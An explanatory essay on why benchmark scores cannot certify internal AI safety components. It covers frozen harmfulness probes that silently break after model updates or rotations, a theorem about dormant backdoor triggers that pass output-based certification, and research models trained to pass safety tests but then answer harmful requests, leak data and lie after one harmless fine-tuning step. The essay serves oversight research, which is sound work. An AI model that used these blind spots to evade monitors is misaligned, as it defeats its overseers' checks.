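# Whether benchmark evaluation can certify the internal components of AI models

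## Benchmarks, internal parts and what certification would claim

Benchmark evaluation means running an AI model on a fixed set of test items and summarizing the quality of its outputs as a number. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and regulators have started to rely on them. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point to several provisions of the EU AI Act where benchmarks have a role, including the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. A deployed model also depends on parts, some inside the network and some attached to it, that do jobs other than writing answers. One common job is detecting dangerous requests. It is a separate question whether a good benchmark score, or a score that stays the same after an update, is evidence that those parts work.

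Suppose a company runs a chatbot on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, and uses a probe to flag harmful prompts. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. When version 0.2 of the model comes out, the company substitutes it for version 0.1 and reruns its benchmarks. The scores hold, so the company releases the update. It doesn't retest the probe because the probe itself hasn't changed.

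The company is fictional, but Shire and Kim (2026) tested this swap in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They left the probe and its alarm level unchanged, and the share of harmful prompts it flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Leaving a probe unchanged through an update seems to be ordinary practice. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes how such monitors are often trained once and then kept fixed while the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) calls the assumption behind this practice an "implicit contract" and the failure "invisible without remeasurement".

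### What a score is, and what a certificate would say

A benchmark is a set of test items plus a rule for scoring what the model does with them, for example 1,000 school maths questions with an answer key. The scoring rule is called the metric, and it applies to the model's outputs. Eriksson and colleagues define it as a way to determine how far those outputs succeed or fail. An aggregate metric averages the scores on all the items into one number. A model that gets 870 of the 1,000 questions right has an accuracy of 87%, but that figure doesn't show which 130 it got wrong. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text, is another such average.

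Certification goes further than reporting a score. It is a judgement, based on specified evidence, that a system or one of its components meets a requirement under specified conditions. For the probe in the Mistral case, a certificate might read, "On version 0.2, at its current alarm level, this probe flags at least 70% of harmful prompts of the kinds tested, and at most 1% of harmless ones." Each part of that claim can be false even if the others are true. The certificate specifies a model version, an alarm level, the kinds of prompt and two error rates, none of which are included in a score of 87% on school maths.

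Using the maths score to certify the model's parts assumes that if its answers are as good as before, its parts work as before. People seldom state this assumption. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue more generally that safety is a property of the whole deployed stack, and that many failures are spread across components and can't be detected from any single output. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements, so it gives a reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't test it.

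### The parts

The host model is the model whose answers the benchmark scores. Today's language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. In Mistral-7B, it has 4,096 entries per token. The residual stream is the running version of that list, which passes from layer to layer. Each layer reads what the earlier layers have left in it and adds its own contribution.

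A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as a sign that some property is present, such as "this prompt asks for something harmful". Shire and Kim built theirs in the usual way, by running 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, through the model, averaging the activations over the tokens of each prompt, and fitting weights that separate the two halves. They held out a fifth of the prompts to choose the layer and the fitting settings. A frozen probe, like the one in the Mistral case, keeps the same weights while the host model changes.

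Probes are popular mostly because they add almost no computation, since the host model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running even a small separate language model as the guard.

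A concept detector is anything inside a network that people take as a sign that a human-recognisable concept is present. One example is a direction in activation space along which activations move when the model is about to refuse. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one source of such detectors. An SAE is a second network that learns to express activations as a combination of many units, called SAE features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher might find a feature that is active almost only on legal language and label it "legal text".

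A learned monitor is a trained system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags what it classifies as dangerous. It can be a probe or a whole language model, such as the version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained to screen conversations between users and a larger Claude model.

### Parts that shape the answer, and parts that only read

Some of these parts sit on the output path, meaning they can change the text the user gets. Examples include the refusal mechanism inside a model and a filter that blocks an answer before it reaches the user. Other parts are read-only, such as a probe that alerts a human reviewer without changing what the model writes.

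The same probe can be on or off the output path, depending on how the system uses its score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. This work informed the misuse probes Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. When the score passes a set level, the system can launch a countermeasure instead of continuing to generate, which puts the probe on the output path. In Anthropic's system, a linear probe scores every exchange, and those with high scores go on to the Haiku classifier. A weighted mix of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. Cunningham and colleagues tested this system in a shadow deployment, which runs a safeguard on live traffic without letting its verdicts reach users. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.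 If the probe stops detecting harmful exchanges, the system also loses the better classifier's check, because those exchanges never reach it.

For a read-only part there is a short argument that the host's benchmark measures nothing about it. Write the benchmark score as

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the host model, $x_i$ is a test item, $y_i$ its correct answer and $m$ the metric. The probe computes something else, $s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$, with $h(x)$ the activation, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. The formula for $B$ contains no $s$. Replace $s(x)$ with a random number for every prompt, so that the alarm goes off by lottery, and each answer $f(x_i)$ comes out the same as before (given the same random seed for the text generation). $B$ is identical to the last decimal. A working probe, a broken one and a pair of dice all get the same benchmark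 score.

Parts on the output path are slightly more likely to affect the score, but only if they are switched on during the benchmark run, and only for certain faults. A filter that started blocking everything would lower the maths score at once. The dangerous fault is a filter that stops blocking anything, and it would not change the score because school maths contains nothing to block.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, call measures like $B$ prediction-side certificates, meaning anything computed only from a model's inputs, its outputs and the correct labels on the certification data. Examples include accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They class methods that read weights, gradients or activations as structural, so a monitor that reads activations counts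 as structural.

The dice argument shows that the score doesn't measure the probe, but the score could still be evidence about it. An update that barely changes the network's internals will tend to preserve both the answers and the probe, so a steady score and a working probe would occur together because they have a common cause. Duan suggests something similar for quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations in fewer bits and aims to preserve its input-output behaviour. In Duan's tests, quantization mostly left frozen probes intact, whereas fine-tuning (further training on new examples) often did not. Only experiments can show how reliable this evidence is, and for which kinds of update. Even reliable evidence may not be enough to certify a probe. Duan makes this distinction for a different tool, which predicts which probes an update is likely to damage, and describes its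 role as "triage, not certification".

### Ten prompts and a threshold

A probe outputs a score for each prompt, and someone has to pick the threshold at which the system flags the prompt. For example, a probe might score five harmful prompts 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and five benign prompts 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 5, the system flags every prompt that scores 5 or more.

The probe then flags four of the five harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 80%, and one of the five benign ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. These two rates, at the threshold in use, are the probe's operating point. Raising the threshold to 6 removes the false positive, and the probe still flags the same four harmful prompts. Raising it to 7 makes the probe miss a second harmful prompt.

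AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs here (the exception is the harmful prompt that scored 4 and the benign one that scored 5), so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

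Now update the host model and leave the probe and the threshold of 5 where they are. Here are three things that could happen to the scores:

| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.96 |
| Every score falls by 3 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 0, −1, −2, −3 | 40% | 0% | 0.96 |
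| Every score rises by 3 | 12, 11, 10, 9, 7 | 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 100% | 60% | 0.96 |
| The order scrambles | 9, 6, 4, 3, 0 | 8, 7, 5, 2, 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.48 |

In the second row, the guard misses about half of what it should catch, and in the third it flags most innocent users. The update leaves AUROC unchanged in both rows because adding a constant to every score doesn't change how any two scores compare.

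Real thresholds are much stricter than this toy one, since nearly all traffic is harmless and a 20% false-alarm rate would make the product unusable. Shire and Kim aim for a false-alarm rate of 1% on benign prompts. For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. At such low rates AUROC is a poor guide even without an update, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including the many that nobody would deploy. For this reason, an earlier Anthropic post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, replaces ordinary AUROC with a version that gives more weight to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that monitors with an AUROC of 0.957 on one test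 caught only 64% of the cases they should have caught, at a threshold chosen beforehand for 5% false alarms.

### Three ways a detector fails

A detector can stop ranking dangerous inputs above safe ones, as in the last row of the table. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, so somebody has to retrain the probe or translate the new activations back into the form the old probe was trained on. Duan tested for this failure using AUROC.

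A probe can also keep ranking well when its threshold no longer fits. The Mistral probe lost half its detections while its AUROC barely fell, from 0.9776 to 0.9733. This problem is easier to fix, since the probe's weights can stay and only the threshold needs resetting, but evaluators have to count alarms at the threshold in use to notice it, because an AUROC check won't reveal it.

The third failure is harder to notice, because the detector scores well on its test while responding to something other than the property it is supposed to detect. A probe for harmful prompts might respond to violent vocabulary and flag a programmer who wants to kill a stuck process. Or it might have learned the writing style of the dataset that supplied the harmful examples. Because of this risk, Duan kept one dataset small instead of adding examples from another source. *Decodable In-Context State and Model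 Output Across Training* (2026) encounters a related problem with probes meant to read a value that the model has worked out internally. If the value also appears in the prompt, a good score may only mean that the probe picks up what is written there. AUROC and alarm counts can both look fine in such cases if the test prompts share the unintended feature that the probe responds to. Exposing the error requires test prompts in which that feature appears without the real property, or the property without the feature.

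### Two benchmarks, two questions

People mix up two kinds of benchmark. One scores the host model's answers. The other scores the part itself, with its own labelled examples and metric, as when Duan runs a harmfulness probe on a held-out set of harmful and harmless prompts. What the host model's benchmark shows about a part is a separate question from what the part's own benchmark shows.

On the first question, the dice argument already rules out direct measurement for read-only parts, leaving only the matter of clues. On the second, a test of the probe is evidence about how it performs on one version of the host, with the prompts somebody happened to collect and the metric they chose. Any of those can differ from what is running in production. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. The Mistral probe passed when Shire and Kim applied those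 criteria, although by then it was missing nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts.

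## Proofs that identical outputs can hide different internals

Replacing a probe with dice breaks the probe without changing the host model. A probe can also stop working when its weights stay fixed and an update changes the host. A few lines of matrix arithmetic show that this can happen even if the new host gives exactly the same answer as the old one to every possible prompt.

### Rotating the activations

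Write the activation at some layer as a row vector $h$, and let $W$ be the matrix of weights by which the next layer multiplies it. In a simple network, everything downstream depends on $h$ only through the product $hW$. Now take an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which means that $QQ^\top = I$. Multiplying by $Q$ rotates vectors (or mirrors them) and preserves all lengths and angles. Change the earlier weights so that the layer produces $hQ$ instead of $h$, and replace $W$ with $Q^\top W$. Then

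$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = h(QQ^\top)W = hW.$$

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output stays the same on every input. A frozen probe with weights $w$ used to compute $hw$ and now computes $hQw$, which is generally a different number.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the rotation is a quarter turn that sends $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. The probe has weights $(1, 0)$, so its score is the first entry, and it flags any vector that scores 2 or more.

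| | Activation before | Score before | Activation after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | (3, 1) | 3, flagged | (−1, 3) | −1, missed |
| Benign prompt | (1, −3) | 1, not flagged | (3, 1) | 3, flagged |

The probe now gets both prompts wrong, and its AUROC on the pair drops from 1 to 0. The next layer's outputs stay the same. Suppose a unit in that layer has weights $(2, 1)$ and computed $2 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 1 = 7$ for the harmful prompt. The rotation turns those weights into $(-1, 2)$, and the unit computes $(-1)(-1) + 2 \cdot 3 = 7$. For the benign prompt, it gives −1 before and after the rotation.

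On the rotated host, the frozen probe produces the same scores that a probe with weights $Qw$ would produce on the old host. If $Q$ is a random rotation, $Qw$ points in a random direction. In Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$ would typically be around $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so $Qw$ would be nearly perpendicular to the trained direction $w$.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) compares the operation to a compiler renaming a temporary variable. The renaming doesn't change what the program computes, but a probe is like an outside tool that still looks up the old name.

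### What normalization layers require

A transformer is more complicated, because every later layer reads the residual stream and a normalization step comes before each block. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that the trick still works for the whole network. They first multiply the embedding matrix (which turns tokens into vectors) by $Q$, so that the residual stream starts out rotated. In each attention or feed-forward block, they multiply the input weights by $Q^\top$, which undoes the rotation before the block's nonlinear steps. They also multiply the output weights and output biases by $Q$, so that what the block adds to the stream is rotated too. If the stream holds $XQ$ and the block adds $ZQ$, the sum is $(X+Z)Q$, so the next block also receives a rotated stream. Finally, they apply $Q^\top$ in the output matrix, which restores the original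 scores for each candidate word.

The normalization step has to commute with the rotation, meaning that the order of the two doesn't affect the result. RMSNorm, a common type of normalization, meets this condition because it divides a vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to the vector's length, and rotation doesn't change length.

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) defines RMSNorm as also multiplying each entry by a learned gain. Each gain belongs to a position in the vector, and a rotation moves the contents of that position elsewhere. Han therefore treats the invariance as approximate for a general rotation when the gains are left in place, with an error that depends on how much they vary. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating changes no output and makes the invariance exact, apart from rounding error.

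LayerNorm, an older type of normalization, causes more trouble because it subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this gives special status to one direction, the one in which all entries are equal. In the earlier example of $(3, 1)$, the mean is 2, so subtraction leaves $(1, -1)$, and a quarter turn makes that $(1, 1)$. Rotating first gives $(-1, 3)$, which has mean 1, so subtraction leaves $(-2, 2)$, which points in a different direction. Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. So we can also rotate the internals of a LayerNorm model without changing its outputs, but it takes one more step.

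### Engineers already rotate models

This invariance matters in practice because it is used to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream so that its entries line up with the directions along which activations vary most, then delete the entries that vary least. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model, and kept 99% of its performance on the test tasks.

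Quantization methods use rotations for a different reason. A few entries of an activation can be far larger than the rest, and a 4-bit format that covers these outliers has little precision left for everything else. *QuaRot* (2024) removes the outliers by building rotations into the weights, using Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal matrices that take little compute to apply. On the smallest Llama-2 model, 4-bit quantization gave a perplexity of 6.10 with Hadamard rotations and 7.45 with random ones, compared with 5.47 for the baseline. A rotation alone doesn't change the outputs, so the difference must come from how accurately the rotated numbers can be rounded. SpinQuant, cited in *HadaCore* (2024), learns its rotations instead of fixing them beforehand.

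Other methods use the same invariance for different purposes. *La RoSA* (2025) uses it to skip small activations, *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses it to store weights more compactly, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses it for private inference. The last method feeds each block a rotated input and gets back a rotated output, leaving the block's computation otherwise intact.

If a team compresses its model this way and leaves a probe on the residual stream frozen, the probe will break for the same reason as in the quarter-turn example. Duan found that quantization mostly left frozen probes intact, but that finding wouldn't apply to a rotated stream unless the engineers rotated the probe too. The rounding might lower the benchmark score by a point, but the team couldn't infer anything about the probe from that drop.

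### The separation theorem

In the rotation argument, the two hosts give the same output for every possible input. The separation theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues instead concerns two models that give the same outputs on everything the certifier tests but different outputs in use.

Its first premise is that the certifier knows only prediction-side certificates computed on test items from some population $P$. These certificates include accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, which is the share of cases in which a set of candidate answers from the model includes the right one.

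The next premise is a dormant coordinate. This is an input feature $v$ that equals zero for every item $P$ can produce, for example the presence of a trigger phrase that no test item contains, or a sensor channel that is silent until something goes wrong. A sound model $f$ gives $v$ no weight. A compromised model $f'$ is the same except that it gives $v$ the weight $A$, so their scores are related by

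$$s_{f'}(x) = s_f(x) + A\,v(x).$$

By the theorem, such a pair has three properties. First, every prediction-side certificate has the same value for both models, because the extra term is always zero on $P$. Second, the models differ in explanation fidelity, which compares a model's sensitivity profile (how strongly its score responds to each input feature) with a reference profile. The sound model matches the reference perfectly and scores 1. The profile of $f'$ has an extra entry of size $|A|$, and a large enough $A$ lowers its fidelity to any chosen level above zero. Third, their accuracy can differ in deployment. If some inputs there have $v = 1$, the scores of $f'$ shift by $A$ on those inputs and its answers flip. The resulting gap in accuracy can be any size below one half.

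Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on a small synthetic problem with 12 features, plus an added column of zeros and a planted weight of 8. The sound and compromised models made identical predictions, with an accuracy of 82.4%, coverage of 88.2% and the same calibration error. The compromised model's fidelity was about 0.19. When the researchers activated the zero column, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9%, while the sound model's stayed at 82.4%.

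It follows as a corollary that any test using only inputs, labels and outputs drawn from $P$ must flag the two models equally often, because its data have the same distribution whichever model produced them. If it wrongly flags the sound model 5% of the time, it flags the compromised one 5% of the time. More test items from $P$ or a better statistic would not change this.

Exact dormancy is a strong assumption, especially for continuous inputs, where few features are exactly zero. The approximate version lets $v$ vary on the test population with a variance of at most $\varepsilon^2$. The gap between the two models' certificates then approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does, while the fidelity gap remains. In the numerical check, coverage differed by less than 0.005 for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1, the accuracy gap grew in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the structural gap stayed near 0.4.

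In this version, "every certificate" is best read a bit more narrowly. Shakhovska and colleagues describe the proof as a Lipschitz argument, which applies to quantities that change at most in proportion to a change in the predictions. The result of a digit-by-digit comparison with stored outputs isn't such a quantity, so the comparison could detect even a tiny difference. The exact version doesn't have this gap, because the outputs on $P$ match to the last digit.

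Shakhovska and colleagues call their construction an "existence witness" and deny that deployed models typically contain such a coordinate. The proof shows that good scores can't guarantee a sound mechanism, but it doesn't estimate how often a model with good scores has an unsound one. A certifier who had grounds to think such pairs were rare could still treat good scores as evidence. The theorem also covers only what one can establish before the deployment inputs arrive, so it doesn't apply to a detector that monitors live traffic.

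Widening the test population to include the trigger phrase would expose the compromised model from its answers alone, but no set of prompts would expose a rotation that way. Broader benchmarks are therefore a partial remedy for hidden behaviour in the host model, but they do not help when a probe no longer matches the model's internal representations.

### Identical today, different after one training step

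Developers often keep training a model after they have certified it. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of querying can certify that a model will stay aligned after such an update, even when the update data are harmless. They call a model aligned if it produces none of a set of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a bomb-making question with a usable answer. The theorem is about robust alignment, which means that the model still produces none of these pairs after a single step of gradient descent on a given update dataset, whatever the step size. Gradient descent nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

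The proof resembles the rotation argument with one restriction removed. It splits the network's last linear layer into two, so that the output is $W_2W_1x$, and then inserts an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between them:

$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x = W_2W_1x.$$

The outputs are unchanged, but the gradients are not, and a suitable $A$ makes one training step produce a forbidden answer.

The effect appears even when the weights are single numbers. Suppose one model computes $1 \times 1 \times x$ and another computes $0.1 \times 10 \times x$. Both return their input unchanged. Suppose we then train each for one step on the example "input 1, target 0.9", with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The error is 0.1, so each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight. In the first model both weights become 0.99, and it now multiplies its input by about 0.98, a small move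 towards the target. In the second model the small weight falls from 0.1 to $0.1 - 0.01 \times 10 = 0$, so the model now returns zero for every input.

A pure rotation would not make further training dangerous. Under plain gradient descent, the updates differ only through $A^\top A$, which is the identity for an orthogonal matrix, so a rotated model and its original still give matching outputs after training. To make further training dangerous, the matrix has to stretch some directions and shrink others, which it can do without changing any answers beforehand. A rotation can still break a frozen probe, so the two results are complementary.

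The amount of hidden misbehaviour grows with the size of the network. In a summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues put the limit at $h - 1$ forbidden pairs from one update, where $h$ is the width of the hidden layer.

Bakman and colleagues also built language models with this property, starting from models such as Llama-3.2-3B. Training rewarded safe answers from the current model and unsafe answers from the model as it would be after one training step on unrelated, harmless data. The resulting models passed standard tests for jailbreak safety, forgetting private data and honesty. After one step on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, they answered harmful requests, leaked the private data and lied. The researchers report that the failure persisted across step sizes and over hundreds of further updates.

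Researchers trained these models to fail, so they are good evidence that passing a test doesn't guarantee anything about the updated model, but weak evidence about what an honest developer's fine-tuning does. A certificate based on outputs, whether for a refusal mechanism or any other part on the output path, must therefore name a model version and lapse when the weights change.

### When a probe finds nothing

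Auditors use probes to test whether a model represents something such as an intention to deceive, and they may be tempted to take a negative result as reassurance.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general reason not to infer identical internals from identical outputs. Its theory describes any observer by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal representation of an input $x$, and let $p$ be a probe that reads it. If $p(\phi(x_1))$ and $p(\phi(x_2))$ differ, then the representations must differ too, because $p$ gives only one reading for each representation. But equal readings don't show that the representations are equal, because the probe can give different representations the same reading.

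A linear probe gives the same score to many different vectors. The one in the quarter-turn example gives a score of 3 to $(3, 1)$, to $(3, -5)$ and to every other vector that starts with 3. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe measures one direction and is unaffected by the 4,095 perpendicular to it. A finding of "no difference" supports the absence of a difference only if the probe preserves all the information in the representation, and a single number computed from 4,096 would rarely do that.

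In the rotated host, for example, the number 3 has moved to the second entry, where the next layer still uses it. The frozen probe therefore gives the harmful prompt a score of −1, well below the threshold, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the update had removed the model's representation of harm.

Mahran's framework is idealized. It treats a model's behaviour as a fixed function of its input, with no memory between tests, and it covers only whether a model draws a distinction, not whether the model can act on it. The result about probes barely depends on these assumptions because it follows from the definition of a function. It is also a modest result, since a probe that separates deceptive from honest prompts shows only that the model represents some difference between the two sets, which may be a difference in writing style.

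### Repairing a rotated probe

An engineer might object that the rotation argument describes a failure to update the probe. Whoever rotates the host can also change the probe's weights from $w$ to $Q^\top w$, which keeps every score the same because $(hQ)(Q^\top w) = hw$. In the example, the weights $(1, 0)$ become $(0, 1)$. The rotated harmful activation $(-1, 3)$ scores 3 again and the rotated benign activation $(3, 1)$ scores 1, so the old threshold still works.

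This holds even when nobody knows $Q$. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took sparse autoencoders trained on one small language model and applied them to another copy, trained separately from a different random start. They reconstructed the second model's activations less well than a constant guess would. McCann then ran both models on a single batch of text and used a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that brought one set of activations closest to the other. With that rotation applied, the share of variance the autoencoders explained came within 0.025 of the share they explained on their own model.

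But repairing the probe requires knowing that it is broken and having access to the activations of both hosts. A team that looked only at an unchanged benchmark score would have no reason to attempt the repair. The objection shows that the information in the host survives a rotation, but the certificate was for the deployed probe, which remains broken until someone repairs it.

### Does ordinary training rotate anything?

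A better objection is that $Q$ is chosen for the proof, and training may not produce such a rotation. To rotate the residual stream without changing the outputs, an update would have to alter the embedding, every block and the output matrix in a coordinated way, and the usual training objective doesn't reward that. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and usually makes small changes to them. Experiments partly support this objection, since probes often still work after the rotations measured in fine-tuned models.

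Training from scratch is another matter. McCann compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and found that the fitted rotations between them looked random. One check uses the distance between a rotation $R$ and the identity matrix, which satisfies

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

For a random rotation, the trace $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. With $d = 512$ that is 32, and the measured distances agreed to within 0.1%. McCann also reports rotations between checkpoints of a single training run. If this held in larger models, it would weaken the argument that continued training does not change the coordinates.

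I would treat these results with caution because they come from one independent researcher and very small models, and one result is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann finds that the autoencoders' output directions match closely across the copies, with an average best cosine above 0.9 on Pythia-70m, but a random rotation should have scattered those directions too. Still, it is safest to assume that the old probe's coordinates are meaningless in a host that a developer has retrained from scratch.

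### Structural tests need tests of their own

The separation theorem does not cover structural methods, and for the pair in the proof, the sensitivity profile immediately reveals the planted weight. Outsiders often can't use such methods, because a customer who reaches a model only through a vendor's interface sees just its outputs. Shakhovska and colleagues therefore conclude that certification against this kind of failure has to be done with access to the internals, for example through audits inside the vendor or by evaluators with a contractual right to the weights.

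Even with access to a model's internals, a structural test may measure the wrong thing. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular way to compare two networks' internals, measures whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Rotating the activations preserves all of those similarities. When Han rotated the activations of a layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, the squared distance between old and new values rose to about 700,000 while CKA stayed at a perfect match. An auditor who relied on CKA would therefore approve an update that ruins a frozen probe. A high CKA doesn't guarantee similar performance either. Han restored a corrupted model's internals to a CKA of about 0.99, but its perplexity remained at least a hundred times worse than the original's.

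The sensitivity audit of Shakhovska and colleagues can also miss a poisoned model, as one of their own experiments shows. To poison a simple classifier that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely, they planted a rare cue in its training data. At the strongest setting, the attacker's messages fooled the classifier 88% of the time. The drift in its sensitivity profile had clearly risen, from 0.10 to 0.18, but was still below their acceptance limit of 0.20, so the poisoned model would have passed.

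A second experiment planted a trigger phrase in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. When a fifth of the training examples in one class contained the phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and coverage on clean data barely changed. The structural audit also missed the attack, because it computed the model's sensitivities on texts without the trigger. The researchers report this as a boundary case. They did only one training run at each poisoning level.

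Mahran's criterion helps in choosing among such tests. It says that an additional monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it distinguishes some pair of cases that the existing monitors treat as the same. CKA does not meet this criterion for a rotated host. Running the frozen probe on labelled prompts, on the new host and at the threshold in use, does meet it, and no structural test is more direct for a probe meant to flag harmful prompts. Two prompts are enough to expose the quarter turn, but showing that a real probe has lost a tenth of its detections takes many more, and the number depends on sampling error.

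## How averages and small samples hide a failed part

A rotation can break a probe without changing any output, so no number of test items would reveal it. Failures in parts on the output path do change some answers, but whether a developer notices depends on how many test items involve the part and how much the score normally varies.

### How a failure shrinks in the average

Suppose a part matters on a fraction $p$ of the test items. If accuracy is $a$ on those items and $r$ on the rest, the benchmark score is

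$$A = pa + (1-p)r.$$

Now the part fails, and accuracy on its items falls by $d$. The new score is

$$A' = p(a-d) + (1-p)r = A - pd.$$

Suppose a general benchmark has 1,000 items, and five of them are harmful requests for which refusal counts as the correct answer. The model gets 850 items right, including those five. Then an update destroys its refusal mechanism. With $p = 0.005$ and $d = 1$, the score falls by half a percentage point, from 85% to 84.5%.

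The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if someone drew a different 1,000 items from the same pool. Here it is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/1000}$, or about 1.1 points, which is more than twice the half-point drop. If each version of the model gets a fresh set of items, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Using more items would solve the problem, but each set would need about 41,000 before the drop amounted to two standard errors.

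### Comparing the same items one by one

Developers usually rerun the same items, so the luck of the draw affects both scores equally. They can then look at the items on which the two versions differ. In the example, five answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If the update had changed answers at random, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability that all five go the same way is

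$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

This is the exact two-sided p-value, and it just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. A sixth loss would bring it down to 0.031.

The same method works on a probe's own test. Suppose an update makes a probe flag 72% of harmful prompts instead of 80%. With different prompts for each version, evaluators would need about 440 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they run both versions on the same 100 prompts and see eight lost detections and no new ones, the p-value is 0.008.

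Real updates are messier, because they also change answers that have nothing to do with the broken part. If the update in the first example had also flipped 20 unrelated answers in each direction, the count would be 25 losses against 20 gains, with a p-value of about 0.55. The statistical signal is gone, but someone can still read the list of changed items. Five lost refusals would stand out there, especially if the evaluators had decided beforehand to check refusals separately. (Anyone who searches a long list for patterns afterwards will find some by chance.)

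### Certifying that a compressed model is equivalent

Developers often claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined how much evidence such claims rest on, using public records of individual answers from models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The data cover 1,707 pairings, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task. Singh measured churn, the share of items on which one version is right and the other wrong. Typical churn was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 pairings with identical accuracy, the two versions got different items right.

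Singh also ran a controlled experiment with GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of 4-bit quantization. On 1,000 school maths problems, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored within 0.58 points of each other, but 9.1% of answers were right under GPTQ and wrong under AWQ, and 8.5% were the reverse. This was the most extreme of eight comparisons. Both methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and drawing a different sample was enough to reverse their ranking in five of the eight comparisons.

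A test that finds no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equivalent, since a small enough test would find no significant difference between almost any two models. Singh therefore separates detection, which means looking for evidence of a difference, from certification, which requires showing that the difference is smaller than a margin $m$ declared in advance. The standard method for certification is a pair of one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. The models pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

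The number of items this takes depends on churn. Each item contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference in correct answers, so when gains and losses nearly balance, the variance per item is about equal to the churn rate $p_d$. For two models that are truly equal in accuracy, Singh gives the required number as

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d.$$

This gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing. Certification requires passing both, which has about a 60% chance. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% would mean replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which requires about 39% more items.

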